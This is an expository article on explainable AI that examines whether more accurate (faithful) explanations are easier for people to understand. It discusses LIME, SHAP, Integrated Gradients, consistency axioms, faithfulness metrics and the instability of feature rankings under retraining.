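# Explanation accuracy and human understanding of AI models

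## What it means for an explanation to be accurate and to be understood

A common argument in explainable artificial intelligence (AI), the research field that tries to make AI models intelligible to people, is that people understand an explanation more easily the more accurately it reflects what a model does. The reasoning is that explanations that track the features a model uses should be consistent with one another where the model behaves similarly, and people should find consistent explanations easier to follow. Carvalho, Pereira and Cardoso (2019) make this argument in two sentences of their survey of the field, *Machine Learning Interpretability*.

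The argument matters because it supports an easy way of judging explanation methods. Researchers often rate a method by a score for explanation quality, computed without human readers, and take a good score as a sign that readers will benefit. Carvalho and colleagues prefer numerical indicators, which make methods easy to compare. Yet they rate the validity of reader-free scores as low, since they don't really measure interpretability and involve no feedback from people. They also cite a 2018 survey by Adadi and Berrada in which only 5% of the papers dealt with assessing explanation methods.

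### A prediction and its explanation

Most of the models in question are black boxes: a person can see what goes in and what comes out, but cannot follow the steps between. Honegger (2018), in *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms*, illustrates the problem with a model that forecasts house prices from three features, that is, three measured properties of each house. The average forecast is 500,000 (Honegger names no currency). For one particular house the model's forecast is 600,000, and the owner would like to know where the extra 100,000 comes from. An explanation might look like this:

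| Feature | This house | Average house | Contribution to the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 350 m² | 300 m² | +40,000 |
| Location | 10 out of 10 | 5 out of 10 | +80,000 |
| Condition | 4 out of 10 | 6 out of 10 | −20,000 |

Researchers call this a feature attribution. It gives each input feature a number for its contribution to one prediction, so a different house would need its own table.

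Two methods for producing such numbers come up again and again in the research. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. LIME generates random variations of the input, for instance by deleting words from a text, and records the model's output for each variation. It gives more weight to variations close to the original, and then fits a simple model to the results, usually a linear one with a handful of features. The coefficients of the simple model serve as the explanation. Formally, LIME looks for

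$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g}\; L(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

where *f* is the black box, *g* a candidate simple model, *L* the mismatch between them near the input *x*, with closeness measured by π, and Ω a penalty for complexity. The fit only has to hold locally. In Honegger's illustration, price may rise in nearly a straight line with size between 190 and 210 m², and do nothing of the kind between 150 and 250 m².

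Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took a different route with SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). It borrows from cooperative game theory, where Lloyd Shapley worked out in 1953 how to divide a joint payout fairly among players who contributed unequally. Here the features are the players and the prediction is the payout. To find the contribution of location, SHAP compares the output one would expect from the model with and without knowledge of the location, repeats the comparison for every combination of the other features, and takes a weighted average:

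$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr]$$

*F* is the set of all features, *S* is any subset of *F* that leaves out feature *i*, and *f(S)* is the expected output given only the features in *S*. With three features, there are four comparisons for location: on its own (weight 1/3), added to size (1/6), added to condition (1/6), and added to both (1/3). Each additional feature doubles the number of combinations, so software usually approximates the sum.

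### Three goals, and what became of them

The vocabulary for judging such explanations goes back to Rüping's (2006) dissertation, *Learning Interpretable Models*, which predates both methods. It set out accuracy, understandability and efficiency as three goals for an interpretable model, and described them as connected and sometimes competing.

Rüping defined accuracy as the fit between the model and the data. Accuracy is a necessary goal because anyone can produce a trivial, easily understood model that has no connection to the data. Rüping called a model understandable if a person can relate it to real things and reason about its implications, whether or not they believe it. For example, everybody understands the sentence "rhinoceroses can fly" and can even work out what it would mean for aircraft safety, but hardly anybody believes it. Efficiency meant that the process of making a model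 more understandable runs fast enough for the user to inspect and adjust the model freely.

Later writers kept the names of the three goals but changed the meanings of two. Both Honegger and Carvalho et al., drawing on *Interpretability of Machine Learning Models and Representations* (Bibal and Frénay, 2016), apply the goals to explanations. They define accuracy as the connection between the explanation and the model's prediction, and efficiency as the time a user needs to grasp the explanation. They include time because almost any model could be called interpretable given infinite time.

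In the later sense, explanation accuracy is how well an explanation reflects what drives the model's output. Other authors call this faithfulness, fidelity or correctness. It differs from predictive accuracy, which is how often the model's predictions are correct. *Interpretable machine learning* (Murdoch, Singh and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes errors in how a model represents the data from errors in how an explanation represents the model.

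If the house in the example sells for 450,000, the forecast was badly wrong, but the table may still be a perfectly accurate explanation of how the model arrived at it. The same is true of a model simple enough to be its own explanation. Honegger describes an equation that forecasts a student's exam score as 10 points, plus 1.5 for each hour of preparation, plus 5 for each point on a mood scale. Anyone who reads the equation knows exactly what the model does, even if real students score quite differently. Murdoch and colleagues observe that practitioners often have to choose between a simple model that is easy to describe accurately and a more complex one that can predict better on complex data.

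### Accurate explanations and convincing ones

An explanation can also convince people without being accurate. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness, their term for explanation accuracy, from plausibility, how convincing an explanation is to people. They complain that many authors conflate the two or don't say which one they are evaluating.

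An explanation can be accurate and still seem implausible. In the LIME paper, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a text classifier to tell newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it sorted 94% of unseen messages correctly. For one message, LIME listed "Posting", "Host" and "Re" among the words behind the prediction. This looks implausible because none of these words has anything to do with religion. But the explanation seems to have been accurate, since "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. If another program had highlighted "God" and "belief" in the same message, most readers would have found that explanation plausible and come away with a false picture of the classifier.

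Some methods are prone to producing plausible but inaccurate explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg point to systems in which a separate component, trained on explanations that people wrote, writes explanations in prose. The component learns to imitate human explanations, but nothing ensures that its text reflects the model's computation. The danger is greatest when someone acts on the explanation. In Jacovi and Goldberg's example, a judge sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with a plausible but inaccurate reason, and believes the model based its forecast on that reason.

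From this they conclude that human judgement should not be used to measure explanation accuracy, because people who understood the model well enough to judge an explanation would not need one. They also argue against treating accuracy as all or nothing. An explanation approximates the model and so loses information, and someone who looks hard enough will nearly always find an input where the two differ. It is more useful to ask whether an explanation is accurate enough for a given model, task or group of inputs. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts both the distinction and the graded view from the 2020 paper.

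An explanation may be accurate and still tell its reader nothing useful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, examined systems with two components, a selector that highlights some words of a text and a predictor that decides from those words alone. Researchers had accepted the highlights as accurate because the predictor receives nothing else. But the selector could encode the answer in the position of the highlights, for example at the start of the text for one class and at the end for the other, so that the words themselves would not matter. To test whether the positions carried such information, Jacovi and Goldberg trained another network to guess each system's decisions from the positions only. For one system working on film reviews, it scored 69%, against 50% for random guessing. They acknowledge that this does not prove the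 predictor used the positions, but it does mean that the accepted definition of accuracy did not rule this out.

### "Consistency" and "efficiency" as technical terms

The argument linking accuracy to understanding depends on consistency, and authors use that word, or similar terms, to mean at least six different things.

| What one compares | What consistency requires | Where the requirement appears |
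|---|---|---|
| The same input, explained twice | Identical explanations | Honegger ("identity") |
| Similar inputs to one model | Similar explanations | Honegger; Carvalho and colleagues ("stability") |
| Two models with the same output for every input | Identical explanations | Jacovi and Goldberg |
| Two different models with similar outputs on one task | Similar explanations, if the models rely on similar relationships | Carvalho and colleagues ("consistency") |
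| An explanation and a person's own account | Agreement with human intuition | Lundberg and Lee |
| A model before and after a change that leaves a feature's contribution as large or larger | An attribution that does not fall | Lundberg and Lee ("consistency") |

A method can meet some of these requirements and fail others. LIME can fail identity simply because it samples at random, so two runs on the same input draw different variations. A method that returned the same attribution for every house would satisfy identity and stability but convey nothing. Honegger therefore adds separability, which requires different inputs to receive different explanations.

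Requiring identical explanations for models with identical outputs assumes that two models make the same predictions only if they reason the same way. Jacovi and Goldberg list this as an assumption behind existing tests, without judging whether it is sound. Models that merely perform similarly on a task may well rely on different features, in which case accurate explanations should differ, as Carvalho and colleagues note. Agreement with human intuition is closer to plausibility than to any of the other requirements, and an accurate explanation of the newsgroup classifier would not meet it.

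"Efficiency" also has several meanings. It can refer to reading time or to computing time, which varies a good deal with the model. Ribeiro and colleagues report that LIME took under three seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction from a random forest of 1,000 decision trees, and around ten minutes to explain one from Inception, Google's image-recognition network. In the theory of Shapley values, efficiency is instead the axiom that the contributions must add up to the difference between the prediction and the average, as 40,000, 80,000 and −20,000 add up to 100,000. Lundberg and Lee call their version of this requirement "local accuracy". Despite its name, this property alone does not make an explanation accurate. A table that credited size with the full 100,000 and the other two features with nothing would also add up, whatever the model had done.

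### How researchers measure understanding

How understandable an explanation is depends on the reader. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that machine learning practitioners may be able to read a small network of probabilities, while laypeople would be more comfortable with a few weighted features. They also suggest that nobody can make sense of a prediction to which hundreds or thousands of features contribute. An experimenter needs some kind of test to find out what a given reader has understood.

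The most direct test is forward simulation, in which a person predicts the model's output, usually with the help of explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg trace the idea to Doshi-Velez and Kim, who proposed it in 2017 as a way of turning explanations into decisions. People see the input and the explanation, but not the model, and say what the model would decide. A reader who sees the average house price and the table of contributions can add them up to get the model's output of 600,000 without understanding the model, so a stricter test would use new houses without their tables. A poor result is ambiguous, since the explanation may have been inaccurate, or accurate but hard to read.

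In counterfactual simulation, the observer sees an input with its explanation and then predicts the output for a changed version of that input. For example, the observer might predict the forecast for the same house with a location score of 5. Subtracting 80,000 gives 520,000, but the model's answer could be different, because the 80,000 is an average over combinations of features and not the effect of one change to one house. Since arithmetic may not give the right answer, the test measures whether the explanation has helped the observer understand how the model behaves beyond the case shown.

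Experimenters can also ask people to state the model's rule, meaning which features count, in which direction and in what combination. This works well for something like the exam equation, where experimenters can check the answers against the known rule. They can't do this for a large neural network, because nobody can write down its rule.

An explanation can improve people's performance on a practical task without helping them understand the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the model when the highlights look sensible, and their decisions would improve, but they would learn nothing about how the model works.

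The easiest measure to collect is self-report, which captures perceived understanding, or how well people say they understand a model. Rüping rejected it in 2006 because asking "do you understand this model" doesn't distinguish people who understood from those who misunderstood or only claim to have understood. Experts' self-reports can also be unreliable. Because experts have little time, studies often rely on very few of them, sometimes on a single expert who has been part of the project from the start. Rüping suspected that this expert's verdict may reveal more about the experience of working with the data analysts than about the model.

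## The argument that accurate explanations are consistent and so easier to understand

Carvalho and colleagues make the argument while discussing a requirement for explanations of neural networks, namely that two networks which always give the same outputs should get the same explanations, however different they are inside. They reason that an explanation is more accurate if it takes account of the features a model used rather than of the model itself. From this they infer that the "explanation consistency achieved by better accuracy will contribute to better understandability" for people. They cite no experiment in support, and the inference runs several claims together. In full, the argument looks like this:

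1. An accurate explanation depends on which features a model uses and how, and not on the model's internal design.
2. So models that behave the same get the same explanation, and a model that treats similar inputs alike gets similar explanations for them.
3. People understand things by noticing regularities, so they understand consistent explanations more easily.
4. So people understand more accurate explanations more easily.

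Carvalho and colleagues don't state the claim about regularities, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it. They also compare only models in that passage. The part about similar inputs comes from Honegger, whose axioms they discuss next.

### The axioms behind the argument

In this research, an axiom is a property that any good explanation method should have. Researchers can prove that a method has the property or find a case where it does not. The requirement that Carvalho and colleagues discuss comes from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017), which proposed two axioms, sensitivity and implementation invariance.

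Sensitivity has two parts. Suppose an input differs in just one feature from a baseline, which is a neutral input that serves for comparison, and the model's output differs as well. That feature must then get a non-zero attribution. Conversely, a feature that never affects the output must get zero. A simple function shows how a method can fail:

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The output therefore rises from 0 at *x* = 0 to 1 at *x* = 1, and stays at 1 after that. Moving from the baseline *x* = 0 to the input *x* = 2 changes the output from 0 to 1, so *x* clearly mattered. But the plain gradient, which measures how fast the output changes when *x* changes very slightly, is zero at *x* = 2 because the function is flat there. A method that uses the gradient as its attribution would therefore assign zero to *x*, the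 model's only feature.

The method that Sundararajan and colleagues designed around their axioms, Integrated Gradients, avoids this. It averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline *x′* to the input *x*, and multiplies the average by the distance travelled:

$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The gradient is 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1 and 0 as it goes from 1 to 2, so it averages 0.5. Multiplying this average by the distance of 2 attributes the full change of 1 to *x*.

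Implementation invariance requires that two networks get the same attributions if they produce the same output for every input. For example, a program that computes 2 × (size + location) must get the same attributions as one that computes 2 × size + 2 × location. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), SHAP satisfies this axiom. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, which pass credit backwards through a network layer by layer, do not satisfy it.

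Lundberg and Lee start from three properties. Local accuracy requires the contributions to add up to the prediction, and missingness gives zero to any feature that is absent from the input. Consistency compares two models, *f* and *f′*, on one input:

$$f'(S \cup \{i\}) - f'(S) \ge f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\ \text{ for every } S \;\Rightarrow\; \phi_i(f') \ge \phi_i(f)$$

As in the formula for SHAP, *S* is any combination of features that leaves out feature *i*. If location adds at least as much to the prediction in a new version of the house-price model as in the old one, for every such combination, the contribution assigned to location must not fall. Lundberg and Lee build on a 1985 game-theory result by Young to show that only Shapley values have all three properties. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) restates this theorem. Consistency in this sense also implies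 implementation invariance. If two models behave identically, the condition holds in both directions, so neither model's attribution can be lower than the other's.

Honegger's three axioms mostly compare inputs to a single model, and Honegger grounds them in human intuition.

| Axiom | In words | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Identical cases must have identical explanations | $d(x_a, x_b) = 0 \Rightarrow d(\varepsilon_a, \varepsilon_b) = 0$ |
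| Separability | Different cases must have different explanations | $d(x_a, x_b) \neq 0 \Rightarrow d(\varepsilon_a, \varepsilon_b) > 0$ |
| Stability | Similar cases must have similar explanations | $\rho(D_{Z_j}, D_{E_j}) > 0$ for every case *j* |

In the formulas, *x* stands for the features of a case, ε for its explanation and *d* for a distance. For models that predict numbers, the stability formula ranks all cases by their distance from a given case, and all explanations by their distance from that case's explanation. The correlation ρ between the two rankings must be positive for every case. For models that sort cases into classes, Honegger instead requires the explanations of all cases in a class to fall into one cluster.

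Honegger thinks people can interpret a method's explanations only if the method meets the axioms at least in part. Meeting them does not guarantee that every user will understand the explanations, since interpretability remains partly subjective. Honegger also prefers to judge the degree to which a method meets the axioms, and later scored LIME and SHAP this way.

### Consistency as a part of accuracy

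In the argument so far, accuracy leads to consistency. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, instead make consistency part of accuracy. They study classifiers and treat an explanation as a property of the input. In one of their examples, a classifier that sorts landscape photos by habitat labels a photo "savannah", and the explanation is "contains a zebra".

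An accurate system of explanations should then have two properties. Consistency means that photos with the same explanation get the same label. Sufficiency means that any other photo with a zebra in it also gets the label "savannah", even if its own explanation is something else, such as "contains a baobab tree". Dasgupta and colleagues measure both as probabilities:

$$m^c(x) = \Pr\bigl(f(x') = f(x) \mid e(x') = e(x)\bigr)$$

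$$m^s(x) = \Pr\bigl(f(x') = f(x) \mid e(x) \text{ holds for } x'\bigr)$$

Here, *f(x)* is the label, *e(x)* is the explanation, and *x′* is a random input from those the classifier receives in use. Averaging over all inputs gives a score for the whole system. The scores depend on where people use the classifier. For example, an explanation of an animal classifier might reasonably leave out marsupials if people use it in North America, but not if they use it in Australia.

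Honegger's identity axiom requires identical inputs to have identical explanations. Dasgupta and colleagues define consistency as how often inputs with the same explanation also get the same prediction, which is harder to satisfy trivially. If a classifier puts half of all photos into each of two classes, giving every photo the same explanation satisfies identity but has a consistency of only 0.5, because two random photos share a label half the time.

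Dasgupta and colleagues prove that their consistency score equals the success rate of a reader who sees only the explanation, knows how often each label goes with it, and guesses labels in those proportions. Always guessing the most frequent label can do better, but it at most halves the error rate. So if consistency is 0.8, even an ideal reader who sees only explanations will be wrong at least 10% of the time.

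This makes theirs the strongest version of the link between accuracy and understanding. The step from accuracy to consistency holds by definition, and low consistency provably limits how well anyone can predict the model from explanations alone. (In forward simulation people usually see the input too, so they may do better than the limit.)

But high consistency does not guarantee that people can use it. Dasgupta and colleagues trained a simple classifier on film reviews and compared four methods that explain its predictions by highlighting words. One method, Anchors, searches for a condition under which the prediction nearly always stays the same.

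| Highlighted words | Estimated consistency | Estimated sufficiency | Share of explanations that were unique |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word with the largest weight in the model | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| The words chosen by Anchors | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| The first word of the review | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| All words | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Highlighting every word is by definition perfectly consistent, since reviews with identical text must get the same label. Yet its estimated consistency is zero, because the estimator can only check an explanation that occurs at least twice. SHAP is also perfectly consistent, Dasgupta and colleagues conclude, because its contributions always add up to the difference between the prediction and a constant, so inputs with the same explanation must have the same prediction. But on a data set about people's incomes, its estimated consistency was 0.02, because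 nearly every person had a unique explanation. Rounding the contributions more coarsely raised the estimate to 0.95.

Even with perfect explanations, it can take many cases to find the pattern. When Dasgupta and colleagues used a decision tree with 2,048 endpoints as its own explanation, they needed about 4,300 cases before the estimate reached 0.9. Unlike this estimator, a person may generalise from explanations that are similar but not identical, but nobody can find a pattern in explanations that have nothing in common.

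An explanation can also meet the definition without being accurate. Suppose every photo with a zebra also shows dry grass, and the classifier responds only to the grass. "Contains a zebra" would then score perfectly on both measures, although the zebra does not affect the output. For feature attributions such as SHAP and LIME, Dasgupta and colleagues analyse only consistency, because it is often unclear whether an attribution for one input applies to another. A method that credited the whole difference from the average to house size would also be perfectly consistent. Dasgupta and colleagues set aside the question of whether explanations make sense to people because they consider it too dependent on human cognition.

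### Does accuracy depend only on a model's behaviour?

The claim that an accurate explanation does not depend on a model's internal design holds if the explanation describes how outputs respond to inputs. Two implementations of the same function give the same output for every input, so any difference between their explanations must come from something other than the function.

The argument applies far better to feature attributions than to explanations of how a model reaches its output. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an accurate explanation as one that reflects the model's true reasoning process. Two programs can sort any list into the same order by quite different steps, so accurate explanations of those steps would differ. Under implementation invariance, that difference would count as a fault.

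Even for feature attributions, "more accurate" has no single meaning. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that established measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. One of these measures keeps only the words an explanation highlights and checks whether the model's score for its prediction stays about the same, while another deletes those words and checks whether the score falls.

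Suppose a model gives the review "great, not bad" a 90% chance of being positive. It also gives 90% to "great" alone, 50% to "not" alone, 80% to "not bad" and 40% to "great bad". If accuracy is measured by keeping only the word an explanation highlights, "great" scores higher than "not" because it preserves the full 90%. "Not" scores higher if the highlighted word is deleted instead, since removing it lowers the probability by 50 points, compared with 10 for "great". Both are reasonable measures of accuracy. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that accuracy is a shared requirement that leaves important choices open, and that the purpose of an explanation has to justify those choices.

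### Does equal behaviour lead to equal explanations?

Carvalho and colleagues consider the objection that two networks might give the same predictions while using different parts of the data. They answer that such networks probably would not return identical predictions for the same inputs. If "the same inputs" means every possible input, this is correct and "probably" is too cautious, because two functions that agree on every input cannot depend on different features.

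This answer fails in practice, though, because people compare models on a limited set of inputs. In *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) built images with a picture of a bird or frog in one half and a caption in the other. They trained one model that relied only on the picture and another that relied only on the caption, and both were right more than 95% of the time. When the picture and caption match, the two models will normally make the same prediction, but accurate explanations should point to opposite halves of the image. Elsewhere in their survey, Carvalho and colleagues accept that accurate explanations can differ between models whose predictions are merely similar.

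Equal behaviour also guarantees equal explanations only if the explanation method stays the same. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with a model that outputs the smaller of two numbers, min(*x*₁, *x*₂). Between the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 3), the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit for this rise to *x*₁, because *x*₁ is the smaller number all along the straight line between the two points. Shapley values give each number 0.5, because neither can raise the output alone. Both methods satisfy sensitivity and implementation invariance, and neither answer is clearly wrong.

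Two versions of one method can disagree as well. Calculating Shapley values requires deciding what the model's output would be without a feature. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, compare two common ways to do this. One fills in the missing feature with values from other cases, regardless of the known features. The other, the conditional version, uses only values that fit with the known features. They report that the two versions agree only if the features are independent.

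Suppose a model forecasts house prices from size alone, but its input also includes the number of rooms, which in this market always rises with size. For a house with a forecast 100,000 above average, the version that fills in missing values without regard to the known ones credits size with 100,000 and rooms with nothing. In the conditional version, the size can be inferred from the number of rooms, so each feature gets 50,000. This violates sensitivity, because the model never uses the number of rooms. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP using the conditional version, but often assume independent features when they approximate it. Sarpong and Commey argue that asking which of two conflicting attributions is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers.

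The claim about similar inputs needs a further condition, because accurate explanations may have to change sharply near a point where the model's behaviour does. Jacovi and Goldberg list as a common assumption that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. They note that this assumption is better for disproving an explanation's accuracy than for proving it, since one pair of cases that violates it is enough to disprove accuracy, while a proof might have to cover every possible input.

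Yeh and colleagues make this connection more precise. They measure inaccuracy by changing the input, using the attributions to predict how the output will change, and averaging the squared error. They show that if an explanation varies much more from input to input than the model does, this error must be large for some nearby input. They also found that averaging explanations over slightly altered copies of an input can make them more stable and more accurate. For gradient explanations of a model that classifies handwritten digits, averaging cut their measure of instability from 0.86 to 0.23 and the error from 4.12 to 1.84. This is good evidence that accuracy and stability often go together when the variation comes from the explanation method rather than the model.

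### Can explanations be consistent without being accurate?

Consistent explanations can be inaccurate, so researchers can't check consistency and take accuracy for granted. The method mentioned earlier, which gives every house the same attribution, satisfies identity and stability but conveys no information. By Yeh and colleagues' measure, this constant explanation is the most stable of all. Honegger's stability formula for numerical predictions does not cover this case, because a correlation with a list of identical distances is undefined. Separability rules out the constant explanation, but a method can satisfy all three axioms and still be inaccurate. For example, it could copy a house's features and present them as its attributions. Identical houses would get identical explanations, different houses different ones, and similar houses similar ones, although the method never used the model.

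LIME, a method that people use, has the same problem. *S-LIME* (2021) applied LIME 100 times to one prediction of a breast-cancer classifier and selected the top five features each time. Only three features came up consistently. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) suggests fixing the random seed, the number from which a computer generates its random draws. LIME then uses the same variations of the input every time and always returns the same explanation. But a different seed could have produced a different explanation. Honegger therefore counts a method that needs a fixed seed as failing identity, whereas Dasgupta and colleagues accept analysing a random method with a single seed.

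*OptiLIME* (2020) describes a variant of LIME that removes the randomness by using existing training examples instead of random variations. This variant is stable, but may approximate the model badly where there are few examples. *GLIME* (2023) traces LIME's instability and its inaccuracy to different causes. The results vary because most of the random variations get tiny weights, which makes the calculation settle slowly, and more computation would reduce this problem. The results are inaccurate because most variations lie far from the input that LIME is meant to explain, which more computation would not change.

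Separability can even conflict with accuracy. Honegger imagines two card transactions that are identical except that one took place in rain and the other in sunshine. Honegger agrees that an accurate method should explain both in the same way, because the fraud model ignores the weather. But separability requires different explanations because the cases differ. Honegger responds by assuming that the model has no more freedom than it needs to represent its prediction function, and suggests that the axioms of Sundararajan and colleagues would ensure this. The axioms cannot ensure it, because they constrain the explanation method and not the model. In this example, the sensitivity axiom makes the explanations identical by giving the weather zero attribution in both cases.

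The conflict can arise even if the model uses every feature. The function 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*) has one feature, and its output is 0 at a baseline of 0 and 1 at both *x* = 2 and *x* = 3. Any method whose contributions add up to the change in output from the baseline must therefore give the feature a contribution of 1 for both inputs, so their explanations are the same. Dasgupta and colleagues' definition of consistency avoids this conflict because it requires different explanations only where the predictions differ.

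### Do people understand consistent explanations better?

The claim that consistent explanations are easier to understand rests mostly on intuition. Honegger asks us to imagine asking twice why a house costs 20,000 more than average. The first answer attributes 10,000 each to its size and its pool, and the second attributes 15,000 to its location and 5,000 to its garage. Honegger expects this to be highly confusing, which seems right, and Carvalho and colleagues make the same point. But the example compares a very inconsistent method with a consistent one, so it doesn't show that readers benefit when a fairly consistent method becomes slightly more consistent.

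Carvalho and colleagues' own survey gives this argument limited support. When they match measures of explanation quality to the properties they are meant to capture, they link only compactness, or how short an explanation is, to comprehensibility. They don't link Sundararajan and colleagues' axioms or Honegger's to it. They also summarise Miller's review of research on how people explain things to one another. Some of that research fits the argument, since people value causes that account for many events. But people also prefer one or two causes to a complete list, and tend to ignore information that conflicts with what they already believe. An accurate explanation of a model that relies on strange features may therefore be harder to accept, however consistent it is.

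Consistency may also help people learn the wrong thing. If a method always credited location with the effect that size had on the model's output, readers would quickly learn the pattern and use it to misjudge new houses. Such explanations would be easy to learn but not understandable, because understandability also requires that they be true.

Even if consistency helps readers, it doesn't follow that more accuracy means more understanding, because a more accurate explanation can also be longer or more complex. Lundberg and Lee point out that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself, which represents itself perfectly. A deep network is not its own best explanation, because nobody can easily understand it. Axioms cannot establish whether consistency helps readers more than the added length or complexity hinders them. That requires experiments in which people see explanations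 that differ in accuracy or consistency and are then tested on what they have learnt about the model.

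## Mathematical results on when accurate explanations vary or fail to inform

Accurate explanations are often inconsistent, and mathematics can show this before any such experiment. Two small examples illustrate why.

### An income threshold and a duplicated feature

Suppose a lender's model uses only income, and outputs 1 (approve) for incomes above 50,000 and 0 (reject) for the rest. Half of all applicants pass, so the average output is 0.5. Income is the only feature, so its attribution must be the whole difference between the output and the average, which is −0.5 for an applicant who earns 49,900 and +0.5 for one who earns 50,100. The two applicants are nearly identical, but their explanations differ as much as this model allows. An attribution that changed gradually between them would misdescribe the model, because the output jumps at 50,000.

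In the other example, a data set contains the same feature twice under different names, so *x*₁ = *x*₂ in every case. One model computes 2·*x*₁ and another computes *x*₁ + *x*₂, so they make the same predictions on the data. If both features are 3 above their average, both models output 6 more than average. An accurate attribution gives 6 to *x*₁ and 0 to *x*₂ for the first model, which uses only *x*₁, but 3 to each feature for the second. Implementation invariance allows these different attributions because the models would give different outputs if *x*₁ and *x*₂ differed.

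Many different models can perform about equally well on the same data. Researchers call this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. Exact duplicate features are easy to spot and remove, but strongly correlated features cause much the same problem and are far more common.

### Rankings that change when someone retrains the model

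Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that when features are correlated, no ranking of them by overall importance can meet three conditions at once. The ranking must match what each model relies on, be the same for every model that comes out of the same training procedure, and place one feature above the other in every pair. The proof assumes that training can produce one model that relies more on the first of two correlated features and another that relies more on the second.

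The proof takes four lines. Suppose the features are income and debt, and the ranking puts income first. Since the ranking is the same for every model, it is wrong for the model that relies more on debt. If the ranking put debt first instead, it would be wrong for the other model, which relies more on income.

Caraker and colleagues checked the proof by computer, but the result depends mostly on the assumption, so the theorem matters only as much as the assumption holds in practice. It seems to hold often. Retraining the model with a different random seed could change the rankings for 68% of the 77 public data sets they surveyed. Their formulas for the size of the effect are less reliable. Boosted trees are models that add up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. For two features with a correlation of 0.9, the basic formula predicts that such a model uses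 the favoured feature 5.26 times as often as the other, but the measured ratio was between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on the depth of the trees.

The retrained models really are different, so this is no problem for someone who wants to understand one particular model. It becomes a problem when people treat the ranking as a fact about the world or have to justify a decision with it. In an example from Caraker and colleagues, a lender's model uses income and the ratio of debt to income. Over 20 retrainings, SHAP can rank each as the main factor about half the time, so the reason given to a rejected applicant would depend on a random seed.

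One approach is to report only what the good models have in common. *Partial Order in Chaos* (2021) does this with diagrams in which an arrow between two features means that all models with a low enough error rank them the same way. The paper acknowledges that nobody knows how much error to tolerate. If one model in 1,000 ranks two features differently, the arrow between them disappears, and a slightly stricter limit on error may bring it back. Caraker and colleagues instead average the SHAP values of retrained models, so that interchangeable features end up tied. With at least 25 models, fewer than 1% of rankings flip. Both methods produce consistent explanations, but these describe a group of models and may be wrong about the one that made the prediction.

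### True to the model or true to the data

The duplicated feature also divides the two versions of SHAP, which differ in how they fill in a missing feature. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, call the version that ignores the known features "interventional" and the conditional version "observational". For the two models above, they give these attributions to *x*₁ and *x*₂:

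| Model | Interventional | Observational |
|---|---|---|
| 2·*x*₁ | 6 and 0 | 3 and 3 |
| *x*₁ + *x*₂ | 3 and 3 | 3 and 3 |

The observational version splits the credit, as it did between house size and number of rooms, so both models get the same explanation. The interventional version gives them different explanations, but it requires running the models on cases that cannot exist, such as one where *x*₁ is 3 above average and *x*₂ is not. Critics object that a model's output for such cases means little.

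Chen and colleagues argue that neither version is better in general. To illustrate the difference, they trained a linear model on health data from 25,535 Americans to predict who would die within five years. The model used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. When they added body mass index to the features to explain, the observational version gave it credit even though the model did not use it. This could help someone who suspects that a model relies on a forbidden feature through correlated features, but Chen and colleagues note that a simple check of correlations would also find this.

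They then compared the versions on two tasks. In the first, they trained a model to predict which borrowers would default on a loan. For each applicant, they took the features with the highest attributions and set them to their averages one by one. The predicted risk fell much faster when they used the interventional version to choose the features. This is close to inevitable because, for a linear model, a feature's interventional attribution is exactly the change that results from setting it to its average, though that change is also what a rejected applicant would want to know.

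The second task was to learn about biology rather than about a model. Chen and colleagues took measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a Lasso model, which tends to keep one of several correlated features and drop the others. Ranking genes by the observational version recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by the interventional version. But the interventional version did about as well once they replaced the Lasso with an Elastic Net, a linear model that spreads its weights over correlated features. Fitting the Elastic Net took seconds, whereas preparing the observational calculation took six hours. So even researchers who care only about the data can often keep the accurate explanation and choose a more suitable model.

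Only the interventional version is accurate in the sense that it reflects what drives the model's output. The observational version mixes facts about the model with facts about the data, and a reader who doesn't know this will misjudge what the model uses. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice between them as controversial.

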